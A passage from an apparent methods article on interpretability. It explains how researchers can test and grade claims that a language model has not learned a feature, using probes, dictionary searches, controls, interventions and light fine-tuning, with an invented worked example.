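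A better combination pairs a dictionary, which has trouble with rare and weak features, with a probe, which has trouble with nonlinear ones. Researchers can measure the joint miss rate by running both on the same controls and counting the controls that both miss. They should also run both on a copy of the model with random parameters to measure the combined false-alarm rate.

### A failed intervention is also a null result

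A failed search provides no direction to ablate, but researchers can still test whether the model uses the feature. They can steer with a vector computed from labelled examples, or use activation patching, which requires no assumption about the feature's direction.

If an intervention doesn't change the output, the model may not use the feature, but the researchers may also have chosen the wrong vector, strength or location. When GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects, backup attention heads can take over if the main ones stop working. Makelov and colleagues therefore intervened on whole groups of heads with the same role. They also measured how much the intervention changed the model's preference for one name in the prompt over the other, which can reveal an effect too small to change its answer.

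A search that tries only autoencoder latents can underestimate how much a model uses a piece of information. Researchers found an example in a model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The prompts describe a child who loves one kind of animal and one sport, and end with "really loved both". When the researchers used supervised features for the animals to edit the activation, the model ranked the new animal above the five others 73% of the time, close to the 77% it reached when they replaced the whole activation. Swapping up to eight autoencoder latents did not reproduce the full effect.

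An intervention needs its own positive control, such as intervening on a known feature at the same location, and its own equivalence test. A successful intervention that adds a vector can show that later layers respond to a feature, but not that the model produces the feature by itself.

### Light fine-tuning

Another option is to train the small model briefly on examples that require the feature. If the model succeeds on new examples after training on a few dozen, it may already have had the feature, and the training may only have connected it to the output. But the training may also have created the feature, so success alone doesn't show which happened.

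Freezing the layers up to the location of interest and training only the later ones makes the test more informative. If the model then succeeds on new examples, the frozen activations must have contained enough information, although the later layers may have learned to compute the feature from it. If the model succeeds only when the early layers can change too, the feature was probably not present at that location in a usable form. A failure may only mean that the training was too short, so researchers should check that the same amount of training works for a feature they know is present.

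### How strong a conclusion the evidence allows

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims that a feature is present on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the model's computation. A similar scale for absence could have five:

| Conclusion | Evidence needed | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Not found with this tool | A full description of the search | The tool misses most features of this kind |
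| Not found by a search that usually works | A high detection rate on matched controls | The model encodes the target differently from the controls |
| Not linearly readable above a stated strength | An equivalence test passed at every location in the claim | The feature is weaker or nonlinear |
| Not used for a stated behaviour | Interventions that work on controls and pass an equivalence test on the target | The model uses the feature for something else |
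| Not learned | All of the above, failed nonlinear probes, chance performance on the task, and evidence from training | Different training would teach it |

The third and fourth conclusions are independent of each other, so a study can reach either one without the other.

Evidence from training is the hardest to get. Huang and colleagues invented a task, controlled how often it appeared in training and trained models of several sizes on it, which let them make a good case that some of the models had not learned it. Most researchers study models someone else trained, so they can rarely claim more than the fourth conclusion.

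### An invented case from start to finish

Suppose a team studying a 12-billion-parameter model finds a latent for "poisonous" that fires on the names of poisonous plants. They then search a dictionary trained on a 400-million-parameter model from the same family and find no such latent.

The researchers first state the claim that, at the last token of a plant's name, no linear probe in any of the small model's 24 layers can tell poisonous plants from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.60 or more. They choose 0.60 because weakening the feature to that level in the large model made its answers about poison no better than chance. To have an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test in all 24 layers, they need about 600 different plant names, because 600 sentences about 20 plants would provide only 20 independent examples.

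The team uses 60 control properties that the small model has demonstrably learned, such as "grows on trees", and that appear in text about as often as "poisonous". The dictionary search finds 21 of them. At that detection rate, someone who thought the feature was 50% likely to be present should still think it 39% likely after the search fails to find it. Linear probes find 57, which puts their detection rate above 87% with 95% confidence. The dictionary search also misses the three that the probes miss, so combining the two methods finds no more than the probes alone. When the team plants directions just strong enough to give an AUC of 0.60, the probes recover 93 out of 100.

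The highest AUC for "poisonous" in any layer is 0.53, with an interval of 0.49 to 0.57, so the claim of absence passes. A nonlinear probe does no better. The model answers questions about poison at chance. Replacing the activations for "hemlock" with those for "parsley" hardly changes the model's preference between "poisonous" and "safe", but it clearly changes its answers about where the plant grows.

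Finally, the team fine-tunes the model on 200 of the names. Its accuracy on the other 400 rises to 58% (interval 54% to 62%), but only if the early layers can change. The model must have known something about those 400 plants, such as their family or their use in medicine. Fine-tuning may have strengthened a faint feature for poison or built a new one from these facts. The team can therefore report that the feature is not linearly readable above the stated strength and that the model doesn't use it to answer these questions, but not that the model never learned it.

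### A cheaper minimum

Few teams will do all this for every feature they fail to find, and most null results don't justify the effort. Training dictionaries takes the most computing time. Cao and colleagues needed 8 to 16 hours on a high-end graphics processor to train their autoencoders, but only minutes to fit each probe.

A reasonable minimum is to state the claim in full, run the existing search on about 20 matched controls, and train one linear probe at each plausible location, reporting its confidence interval and the number of independent examples. This takes perhaps a day or two, mostly to choose and label the controls. The full procedure is worth doing when the absence is the main finding, as in a claim that an ability emerges only in large models. If a team can't run even the controls, it should report only that it did not find the feature with this tool.
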